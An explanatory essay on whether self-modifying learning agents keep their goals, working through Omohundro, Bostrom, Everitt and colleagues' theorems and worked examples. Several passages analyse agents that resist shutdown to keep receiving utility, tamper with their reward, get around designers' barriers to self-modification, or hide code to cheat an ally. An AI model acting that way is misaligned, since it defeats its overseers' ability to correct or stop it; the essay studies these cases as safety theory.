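# Whether a self-modifying learner keeps its goals

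## What it means for a learner to rewrite itself and keep its goals

A self-modifying learner is an agent, usually a computer program, that can change its own code. It might do this to think faster, to learn from less data or to repair a fault. Its goals are part of the same code, so it could change those too, and it would then use all its abilities to pursue the new goals. In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Researchers have since proved formal versions of his argument and found cases where it fails.

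People face a version of the same problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses the term "transformative experiences" for experiences, such as becoming a parent, that a person may choose knowing they will change what she wants in ways she cannot foresee. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) treats these experiences as a limiting case of a system that revises the standard by which it judges its own changes. Artificial agents are easier to reason about because one can specify them completely.

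### The agent model

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts with an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that specifies an action for every possible history.

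The agent also needs a prior, ρ, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possibilities before seeing any evidence. When a percept arrives, the agent updates its beliefs by conditioning, the standard Bayesian method. It discards the possibilities that the percept rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. The prior itself does not change.

Goals enter as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a number, higher for what the agent prefers. In this model the number is a sum. Each step earns a utility u between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, shrinks it for every step of delay:

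U = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the agent runs. The agent cannot know which course of events will follow, so it compares policies by expected utility, which is the average of U over all possible courses of events, weighted by probability.

As an example, a robot is looking for ore that lies at either a northern or a southern site, and it has enough power for one dig. Its prior probability that the ore is in the north is 0.6. It can dig at the first step, or survey first and dig at the second. The survey is right 80% of the time. Finding ore is worth 1, anything else is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

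Digging north at once has an expected utility of 0.6. We can find the value of surveying first by working backward through the decision tree from the dig. The survey reads "north" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Given that reading, the probability that the ore is in the north rises to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86, so the robot digs north. The survey reads "south" with probability 0.44. The ore is then in the south with probability 0.32/0.44, about 0.73, so the robot digs south. Overall, the robot finds ore with probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Because the ore comes one step later, the plan's expected utility is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is more than 0.6, so the robot should survey first. Its plan also remains the best one after either reading, a property called dynamic consistency that not every agent has.

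### Learning and rewriting

The robot in this example learns from its survey, which either raises its probability for northern ore from 0.6 to 0.86 or lowers it to 0.27. But its program does not change, because the policy "survey, then dig where the reading points" already covered both readings.

The same is true of learners whose behaviour changes much more. Q-learning is a standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and updates the table after every step. A Q-learning agent may turn left at a junction on Monday and right on Friday. But Friday's table follows from Monday's table and what happened in between, so the same rule connects the agent's history to its actions throughout. Everitt and colleagues therefore do not count Q-learning,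 or the similar method SARSA, as self-modification.

In their model, each action of a self-modifying agent both does something in the world and names the policy that will choose the next action. The model uses names because if an action could specify any policy at all, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name. An agent that always names its current policy does not modify itself. Their example of an agent that might modify itself is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

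The line between learning and rewriting depends partly on how one describes the program. A program that will later overwrite itself can also be described from outside as a single rule from histories to actions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to replace a policy that includes self-modifying actions with an "effective policy" that has the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The line also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, as Koch stresses. When engineers train a neural network from outside, the network does not modify itself. But if the network and its training procedure are treated as one system, that system does change itself, and Koch is willing to call this a shallow kind of self-modification. Here, "rewrite" means only a change that an agent makes to its own program beyond what its existing learning rule already does. The agent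 that results from a rewrite is the original agent's successor.

Systems that rewrite themselves in this narrower sense exist. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the results and keeps the successful variants in an archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it so that the system can also edit the procedure that generates improvements. Neither system changes its own goals. Koch observes that the criteria for selecting a variant in the Darwin Gödel Machine still come from outside, and he finds no uncontroversial case of a current AI system that revises the criterion by which it judges its own changes.

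### What a rewrite can touch

Researchers divide up the learner in different ways. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, list its update rule, its representation, its architecture, the computing substrate it runs on and the filter that approves edits. For example, a learner that fits curves to data might change how it searches by switching to another fitting method, or change what it can conclude by allowing more complicated curves. Their list leaves out the utility function, which sits outside the learner and is used to judge the edits. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) does include a "reward or utility interface" among the parts an agent can alter.

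Five parts matter most to whether goals survive. Each row below changes one of them in the ore robot and leaves the other four unchanged. The last two columns give the expected utilities that the rewritten robot would calculate.

| Part | Before | After | Dig north now | Best plan with a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | Ore from either site is worth 1 | Only northern ore is worth 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
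| Prior | North has probability 0.6 | North has probability 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Decision rule | Take the best option | Take the first option worth at least 0.5, starting with "dig north" | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Learning algorithm | Condition on the reading | Ignore the reading | 0.60 | 0.54 |

All five rewritten robots skip the survey and dig north. Someone who saw only this decision could not tell whether a robot had new goals or new beliefs, or had become impatient, easily satisfied or prone to ignoring evidence. Koch points out that, in general, a change in behaviour does not show which part of a system has changed, and he proposes testing the system on several tasks to find out. If only a local habit has changed, the system should learn new tasks much as before, whereas a change to its learning procedure should affect how it learns all of them.

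### Four senses of keeping a goal

If the robot rewrites itself, keeping its goals could mean that its successor stores the same utility function, ranks outcomes the same way, makes the same choices, or still achieves what the original robot aimed for. For any two of these, one can be true while the other is false.

A robot's stored utility function can change without changing how the robot ranks its options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. If the ore robot doubles every number in its utility function, all its comparisons stay the same. A robot can also lose its ranking while the stored function stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world, and which then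 replaces that model. If the ore robot's function counts "lodes" and its improved geological model has no such category, the code is unchanged but no longer ranks anything.

A learner can also make the same choices with a completely different stored function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal under a utility function that gives full utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. A robot that adopted this function for its current policy would keep surveying and digging exactly as before, but it would no longer care about ore.

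In the discount row of the table, the rewrite changes the robot's decision but not its ranking of outcomes. Ore now, ore one step later and no ore are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 before the rewrite, and 1, 0.7 and 0 afterwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that where chance plays a part, the order of outcomes is not enough to determine what to do. The agent also has to rank gambles, such as a 0.8 chance of ore later against a 0.6 chance of ore now. A change to the utility function preserves the ranking of gambles only if it multiplies every value by the same positive number, adds the same constant to every value, or does both. Agents that rank all gambles the same way can still choose differently if they have different priors, because they will disagree about which gamble they face.

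An agent can also fail at its goal while keeping its stored function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test world in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses a point for every step. On the way it can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky. The whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves at random most of the time. The coin is still worth 50 points to the agent after it drinks, but the agent has great trouble reaching it.

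*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes the reverse case, in which an agent serves its goals by changing its ranking. An agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to make deals with it. After the change, it ranks keeping its word above some things it used to prefer, but it may get more of what it originally wanted.

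Lastly, an agent may need to choose differently to achieve the same goal. Suppose the ore really lies in the north nine times out of ten. The original robot surveys first and averages 0.72, while the successor with the corrected prior digs at once and averages 0.9. If the old prior had been right, the same rewrite would have lowered the robot's average by 0.12.

### Why a goal might last

One reason an agent may keep its goals is that it cannot change them. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, such an agent has only one policy name to choose from, which makes it an ordinary agent again. Its goals are safe for as long as the restriction holds. *seeking collaborators*, a call for researchers to work on self-modification, gives the engineering objection to relying on this restriction: if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are "in a fight with it"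 and must never give it that chance.

An agent can also keep its goals by luck. It may be able to rewrite itself yet predict its future as if a rewrite would not change its behaviour. It then rates every rewrite as equal to leaving itself unchanged, and it keeps its goals only if it happens to choose an option that preserves them.

A realistic agent has a reason to keep its goals, because it predicts how a rewrite will change its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes how a successor with a different function scores lower once it starts to act differently from how the present agent would. A successor that stored a different function but acted the same would not score lower. The paper claims no absolute guarantee that the agent will keep its utility function, and in some of its simulations the agent lost the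 original.

Goals that last because the agent prefers to keep them are usually called reflectively stable. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason to accept any rewrite of its goals or decision rule. Some definitions are stricter. *Reflective stability*, a glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, says that a stable agent will build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. The entry's example of an agent that fails this test is a satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough. A satisficer will approve another satisficer, but it may equally approve a maximiser, which always takes the best option, because it expects the maximiser's results to be good enough too. It has no particular reason to switch, but also no reason not to. Demski and colleagues prove theorems about the weaker kind of stability. Their agents never strictly prefer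 to modify themselves, but could still do so when indifferent.

Some decision rules fail even the weaker test. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends its own replacement in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already rewarded those it expects to turn down a smaller, certain sum. Passing the test does not make a goal good, since agents with quite different goals can each want to stay as they are. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) presents this as a general feature of self-modifying AI.

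Omohundro's claim, and the dispute about it, concern goals that last because the agent prefers to keep them. "Goals" here is best read as the agent's ranking of outcomes, including gambles. Requiring the stored utility function to stay the same would be too strict, since doubling every number in it would fail the test without changing the ranking. It would also be too lax, since de Blanc's agent would pass. Requiring identical choices would rule out correcting a mistaken prior. Achievement matters as the standard for deciding whether to accept a rewrite. A realistic agent accepts one only if it expects its successor to do at least as well by its present utility function. A successor with the same ranking will usually do best by that standard. The agent that makes itself honour contracts is an exception, because it gives up part of its ranking to get more of what it wanted before.

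## The argument that a rational agent will protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2009) considers a chess-playing robot that can change its own software. Most of the robot's actions affect one game, but a rewrite affects every future game. A rewrite that speeds up its learning would improve its play from then on, but one that subtly changes its goals would make it behave badly, by its present goals, for just as long. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before it changes anything. He also expects it to make its goals explicit, because its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. Later versions will make their own rewrites and need to know exactly which goals to serve.

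The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the resulting aim "goal-content integrity". His argument concerns final goals, meaning things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent should change its other goals whenever it learns something relevant. The ore robot wants to dig in the north only as a means to finding ore, so it should drop that aim if the survey reads "south". The argument for protecting final goals has three premises and a conclusion:

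1. The agent chooses between actions, including rewrites, by its present goals.
2. A successor with different goals would serve the present goals less well.
3. The agent can foresee this.
4. The agent therefore declines the rewrite.

The usual illustration is Gandhi and the murder pill. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. He judges the choice by what he wants now, so it does not matter that he would afterwards be glad to have taken the pill, or that he would then be very good at getting what he wanted.

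Suppose someone offers the ore robot the rewrite that makes it value only northern ore and skip the survey. Judged by its present utility function, accepting would lower its expected utility from 0.72 to 0.60, so it declines. It would accept if the offer also came with a certain gain worth more than 0.12 by that function. The argument therefore gives an agent a reason to keep its goals, but a large enough benefit can outweigh that reason.

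### What the premises require

The premise that an agent chooses by its present goals can seem obvious. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips considers making thumbtacks instead. It needs some way to compare the two goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that the agent has not switched yet, so it will ask which goal leads to more paperclips.

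The argument presupposes that the agent has a consistent set of goals. Omohundro's reason for expecting this comes from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Other agents can exploit such preferences. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that is safe from all such losses behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now, but Omohundro thinks a system inspecting its own code would try to remove the rest. Bostrom is more cautious about a related argument concerning beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs, and fixing them takes effort. So an agent may remain less consistent than the argument assumes,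 and it may then be unclear which goals a rewrite should preserve.

What the goal refers to also matters. A chess robot may keep a count of its wins in a memory register. If its utility function refers to the register, the robot can do very well by increasing the number and never playing chess. Omohundro compares this to the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and stopped eating. He thinks a utility function that refers to actual games avoids the problem. Miller and colleagues add that a robot that tampers with its register has kept its goal, but its designers were wrong about what that goal was.

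The premise that a successor with changed goals would do worse applies to goals about the future that the agent itself will help achieve. Bostrom considers the reason to preserve goals more basic for software than the reason to survive. If a program can copy itself, stopping one copy does little harm to its goals, provided another copy with the same goals keeps running. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For an agent with a utility function, a natural account is that promoting a goal means raising expected utility, but there may be no such account for an agent with less precisely defined goals.

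The argument is usually about very capable systems because it assumes that the agent can foresee how an action will affect its goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* claims that an entity that cares only about maximising its utility function, and is intelligent enough to predict that an action will alter that function, will never choose the action. A less capable agent might choose it without realising its effect. Omohundro and Bostrom both recognise, however, that even a capable agent may sometimes choose to alter its utility function.

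Omohundro doubts that designers could avoid the question by forbidding a system to modify itself. If modifying itself would serve the system's goals, he argues, it will look for a way around any barrier. A system with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computations, or run a new program on top of the old one and edit only the new one. He concludes that designers should accept that such systems will improve themselves and focus on how they behave when they do.

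### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored in the machine's memory. First, an odd utility function might refer to itself. An agent that values the time during which its stored function reads zero should overwrite the function with zero. Second, storage may use so many resources that the agent gains by deleting parts of the function it never expects to use. Omohundro finds the third exception the most interesting and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent may deter an attacker by changing its utility function to value revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and letting the attacker see the function.

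Bostrom's list, like Omohundro's, includes storage costs and commitments to other agents. He adds that an agent may have a reason to change its goals because others care what they are. He also says that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Such a goal could explain why people sometimes choose to change what they value. Someone who decides to have a child may not particularly like children now, but may expect to value the child for its own sake later. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or that they may want the experiences and social role of a parent and accept the change of goals as part of it.

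Commitment is the exception that needs testing, because there is an argument that it cannot happen. Suppose π is the best policy by the agent's present utility function U, and π′ is the best policy by some other function U′. Switching to U′ can be an improvement by the standard of U only if π′ does better than π by that standard, but π is already the best. And if π′ were better, the agent could keep U and follow π′. Miller and colleagues answer that changing the function can itself be one of the actions that make π′ succeed, because other agents respond to the function. In their example, a villain will shoot the agent, and then destroy everything it values, unless it changes its utility function. The villain has a brain scanner, so the agent cannot just pretend to have changed.

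One of their games shows the same thing. Alice can treat an agent nicely or meanly, and the agent would like to promise her a reward for being nice. Suppose the agent gets 10 if she is nice and 0 if she is mean, and giving the reward reduces its payoff by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the agent does better by breaking its promise, because it keeps 10 instead of 7. Alice can read the agent's code, so she foresees this and is mean, and the agent gets 0.

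Now suppose the agent first changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise. After nice treatment, paying the reward is worth 7 and refusing is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent will pay. Alice can see this, so she is nice. The agent ends up with 7 by its original function, which is why an agent maximizing that function would make the change.

If Alice could not read the code, she would act the same way whether or not the agent had changed, so the agent could gain nothing by changing and might lose 3. Miller and colleagues expect three conditions to hold in most cases where an agent wants a new utility function. The agent expects to do better as measured by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its function. They might read the code, use a program that inspects the code and reveals only the utility function, or watch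 what the agent does. The benefit also depends on the agent having no other way to commit itself. If its decision rule already made it keep promises, and Alice could see that, it would get 7 without changing its goals. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that might adopt altruistic goals because its choice is evidence of what similar agents will choose. It could instead keep its goals and act each time as if it had the altruistic ones.

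Commitments can also backfire. In another of the games, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find any share below $80 intolerable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents get nothing. Being unable to lie can also hurt an agent. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker knows that the agent can lie, it learns nothing from the agent's claims and raids the surrounding fields, and the agent loses, say, 2. If the attacker knows that the agent cannot lie, it will leave when the agent announces a strong castle. But when the castle is weak, the agent's silence reveals this, and the attacker destroys the castle, so the agent loses, say, 10. The honest agent therefore loses 5 on average, compared with 2 for the agent that can lie.

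How much an agent would change its utility function depends on how powerful the other agents are. Miller and colleagues expect an agent much more powerful than all others to leave its function alone, because it need not worry about how they treat it. An agent facing a few strong others would probably make some changes. When many equally matched agents are struggling to survive, Miller and colleagues think an agent might give up almost all of its original function, and the survivors might end up with nearly the same goals.

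A change that an agent makes to serve its original goal can still put that goal at risk later, because the changed agent makes the next decision using its new goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. To make it binding, each changes its utility function to give half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips under their current function. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it approved each change by the function it had at the time.

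The original agent could have prevented this if, when it first changed its utility function, it had added a huge penalty for any later change that is worse by the original function. But that would make it a less reliable ally, since its partner wants the new concern for thumbtacks to last. The original agent might prefer to cheat by hiding a program that later restores its old function. Its successor would then have a reason to find and delete that program. In all these cases, each agent decides by the utility function it has at the time, as Omohundro's argument assumes. But the argument also assumes that a successor with different goals always serves the present ones less well, and that premise is false.

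### How often keeping a goal pays

Exceptions can also arise without other agents. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia that repeatedly chooses between two buttons and currently wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing either button makes Sia want only to press the other. Sia has no reason to protect its goal here, because pressing the left button both serves the goal and removes it.

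Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will do something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent may likewise benefit from keeping its goals intact but decide that guarding them is not worthwhile. Bostrom identifies a benefit of guarding them, but an agent that could spend a year either checking its code for unwanted edits or making paperclips has to compare the two.

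To test for a general tendency, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. The odds are no longer even when Sia chooses now and again later. In Gallow's example, Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them, after which it will certainly choose *a*.

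Suppose that Sia cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*. Half the time it prefers *b*, and it should keep its desires. The other half it prefers *a*, and it does not matter what it does. So Sia never has a reason to change its desires.

Sia might also care about the change itself, for instance because it likes novelty. It could then bring about three outcomes: *a* with its old desires, *b* with its old desires, and *a* with new ones. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever of the first two it now prefers, but if it changes them, it gets the third. Gallow shows that Sia is more than 50% likely to keep its desires. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 2/3. With nine later options instead of two, it would be 9/10.

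Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the aims that Bostrom expects almost any intelligent agent to have, which also include survival and acquiring resources. But his result holds for only one simple decision. He expects the same mechanism to operate in many others, but he can't say how many because he has no way of assigning probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that Sia's desires are drawn at random, though he notes that an agent trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task. And the 2/3 chance that Sia prefers to keep its desires doesn't measure how much it would sacrifice to keep them.

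### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that a rational agent may abandon a goal even when it gains nothing by doing so.

Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, while ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Bostrom's argument has to rely on means-rationality because he wants it to cover agents with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and he takes no position on whether some goals are irrational. He mentions a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man could be an excellent planner even if his preference is irrational. To fault an agent for giving up a goal, Bostrom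 therefore has to show that it failed to take the means to a goal it had, rather than that the goal was worth having.

According to Southan and colleagues, an agent that lets itself lose a goal need not at any time be neglecting the means to a goal it has. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She doesn't press it, but she paints all that day, so she is working towards the goal while she has it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it to be blue, so she is not neglecting the means to any goal she has then.

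A natural reply, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants a blue wall, and she knows she will not get one without pressing it. Pressing the button is therefore as necessary to her goal as buying enough paint. They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will later lack the means to one's goal, as Marian would if she poured away the second day's paint. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Dropping her goal can stop Marian from finishing the wall only once she has dropped it, and by then finishing the wall is no longer her goal.

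This answer places the failure at the time when the wall stays unpainted, but means-rationality concerns what people do towards their goals, not whether they achieve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines the instrumentally rational person as one who "adopts suitable means to her ends". If Marian presses the button and a storm then knocks the wall down, she does not achieve her goal, but she has not been irrational. If she never buys any paint, she has been irrational even if a neighbour happens to paint the wall blue. So the fact that the wall stays unpainted only after the goal has gone does not settle whether she was irrational before. Brunero makes a related point in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, where he criticises as too narrow a theory on which the requirement to take the means begins only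 when a person acts towards the end.

The theory he criticises is Sergio Tenenbaum's, and it raises a different difficulty for the timing problem. Tenenbaum thinks that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it (Andreou 2023). *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of listening to the radio. At every moment a person may most prefer to go on listening, but if they always do, they will never complete any longer project. If Tenenbaum is right, Marian could be irrational even if there is no moment at which she fails. This does not show that she is irrational, because unlike the radio listener, she no longer has the neglected goal.

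The harder question is whether the exception for goals is justified. Suppose Marian must press one button to keep her goal and another to keep the use of her right arm. If she ignores either, the wall will stay half painted. If she wants the wall to be blue, the two buttons are equally important. Neither would matter if a hired painter were going to finish the wall anyway. Her goal is useful here in the same way as her arm, because it will cause her to paint. Treating the buttons differently requires assuming that her goal gives her no reason to care what happens after she loses it.

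A commenter in the online discussion *To What Degree Do We Have Goals* compares two kinds of desire. Someone who wants peace on earth would not press a button that removed that desire, but someone who "wanted" heroin would press one that removed the craving, and would consider the problem solved. Gandhi's objection to murder is like the desire for peace. He wants people to stay alive even if he stops caring about them, so the pill would be a disaster by his present standards. If Marian's wish for a blue wall is more like a craving, she can let it go without losing anything she now cares about.

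The timing problem refutes the claim that means-rationality forbids every agent from dropping a goal. An agent may want something only for as long as it goes on wanting it, and the argument for goal protection does not apply to that agent. Bostrom's argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent's present goals cover what happens after it stops having them. With that premise, the delay objection succeeds. If a blue wall is worth 1 to Marian and pressing the button subtracts 0.01, she expects 0.99 if she presses and 0 if she does not, and she can calculate both numbers on the first day.

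Omohundro's agents satisfy the premise because their utility functions rank outcomes in the world, including those that follow a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues turned this version of the argument into a theorem. But a program can also be written to score each future step by whatever utility function it has then, and such a program would have no reason to refuse the pill.

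## Three ways of valuing a future self

Whether a program would refuse the pill depends on how it calculates the value of taking it. Everitt and colleagues compare three methods. In one version of their model, each action includes a choice of the agent's next policy. In the other, each action includes a choice of the agent's next utility function, and the agent's future self follows the best policy for that function.

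The agent values each action by adding up two things:

value of an action = expected utility of this step + γ × expected value of all later steps

There is only one way to fill in this formula for an agent that cannot change, but an agent that can change must decide which utility function to use to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each step by the utility function it will have after that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue, even when the action it is considering would replace that policy. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what its successor would do.

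### A chess program with a bug

Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move, and its utility function returns that reward. A bug in the interface also lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the program earns 0.6 a step and its discount factor is 0.9. After the rewrite it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 a step by the old measure. If it leaves itself alone, all three kinds of agent expect 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. They disagree about the rewrite:

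| Agent | Whose utility function judges | Whose policy acts | Value of the rewrite | Value of no rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The successor's | Either | 10 | 6 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | Its own | Its own | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its own | The successor's | 1.5 | 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well and get 0.6 at every step. The realistic agent still makes a good move at the current step, because the rewrite takes effect only at the next one. It expects 0.6 now and 0.1 at every later step, which adds up to 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

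A small bonus is enough to end the ignorant agent's indifference. If the rewrite came with a bonus worth 0.01, the agent would compare 6.01 with 6 and accept, although it would lose about 4.5 by its own utility function. For the same reason, an ignorant agent would drink the whisky in the gridworld of Leike and colleagues. It would count the 5 points for drinking and still expect to walk straight to the coin.

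An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if its model of the world includes rewrites, because the ignorance lies in how it calculates value. In a 2018 review of AI safety research, Everitt and colleagues point out that Q-learning has this flaw. It values each action as though the agent will act optimally from then on, so it doesn't account for anything that might change how the agent behaves.

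### Why hedonistic and ignorant agents go wrong

Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues generalises the hedonistic agent's choice. Let u′ be the utility function that gives 1 to everything. After any history, no policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that installs u′ at every step, because this policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any utility function in the model allows. A hedonistic agent would still choose the rewrite even if it correctly predicted its successor's careless play, because the successor would give that play the maximum utility.

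The number 10 means little on its own, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents. A successor whose function always returns 1 and one whose function always returns 0 both have no preferences. Yet a hedonistic agent would do anything to become the first and would avoid becoming the second.

The agent's behavior after such a rewrite is less certain. Everitt and colleagues think it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep getting high utility, which could make it hard to stop.

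Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, derive a similar survival-seeking agent in a different way. They give a reinforcement-learning agent a "delusion box", which lets it choose its own inputs, including its reward. They also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The agent sets its reward to the maximum, and it can then lose reward only if something replaces its code. In the simple case they analyse, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that makes the box output only zeros. The best policy for earning reward is then also the best one for keeping the code intact.

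Such an agent may also stop exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action. The agent will eventually stop trying that action for good, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless.

Theorem 15 concerns ignorant agents, which assign the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in one rewrite. The policy an ignorant agent rates best may therefore include a rewrite that ruins the agent's performance, for instance by damaging its circuits.

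### Why a realistic agent stays on course

Theorem 16 formalizes Omohundro's argument. Suppose an agent's original policy is the best one by the realistic method. Later policies may replace it, but at every step the agent reaches, the policy in use picks an action exactly as good, judged by the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have picked.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim is true at the start, and that if it is true at one step then it must be true at the next:

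1. At the first step, the original policy is in charge, and it picks a best action by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy in charge at some later step also picks a best action. That action includes the choice of the next policy.
3. Suppose the next policy would act badly after some percept that might come next. Keeping the original policy would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other.
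4. The same move combined with the original policy would then have had a higher expected value, so the action in step 2 was not a best action after all. This is a contradiction, so the next policy also acts well after every possible percept.

In chess terms, the agent's fifth move also determines who plays the sixth. If the new player would blunder after even one possible reply, choosing that player was a mistake on the fifth move. The argument depends on the agent giving every percept a nonzero probability. If it thought a reply impossible, a blunder after that reply would not lower the value it calculates for the fifth move.

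The guarantee covers every percept the agent might receive, but only the actions it actually takes. The ore robot always surveys before it digs. Its successor might contain an absurd rule for what to do after digging without a survey, and the original robot would have no reason to object, because it expects the successor never to dig without one. That expectation is correct under the theorem's assumptions, but a fault or an outsider could force the successor to dig first, and it would then follow the absurd rule.

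The theorem also protects the agent's behavior but not its stored utility function. A realistic chess program could replace its goal of winning with a utility function that rewards it simply for following its current policy, because it would still play as well as before.

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a related result, Proposition 4 in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also picks a move and a next policy together, but he adds a rule for ties. If keeping the current policy is one of the best options, the agent keeps it, since changing would take effort and bring no improvement. The agent could then switch only to a strictly better policy, which would have to do better after some particular observation. But the current policy already takes the best option after every observation, so the agent never switches.

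This proof relies heavily on the tie rule. In the chess example, the ignorant agent values both options at 6, so under Hibbard's rule it would keep its utility function too. Everitt and colleagues note that his proposition does hold for ignorant agents. It shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. They consider their result more relevant to safety because designers want an assurance that things cannot go wrong, which Hibbard's result does not provide.

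Hibbard applies his result to changes in the utility function and the discount factor, but not to changes in how the agent predicts. An agent must use its past observations, not its present predictions, to discover that different predictions would be more accurate.

### What the theorem assumes

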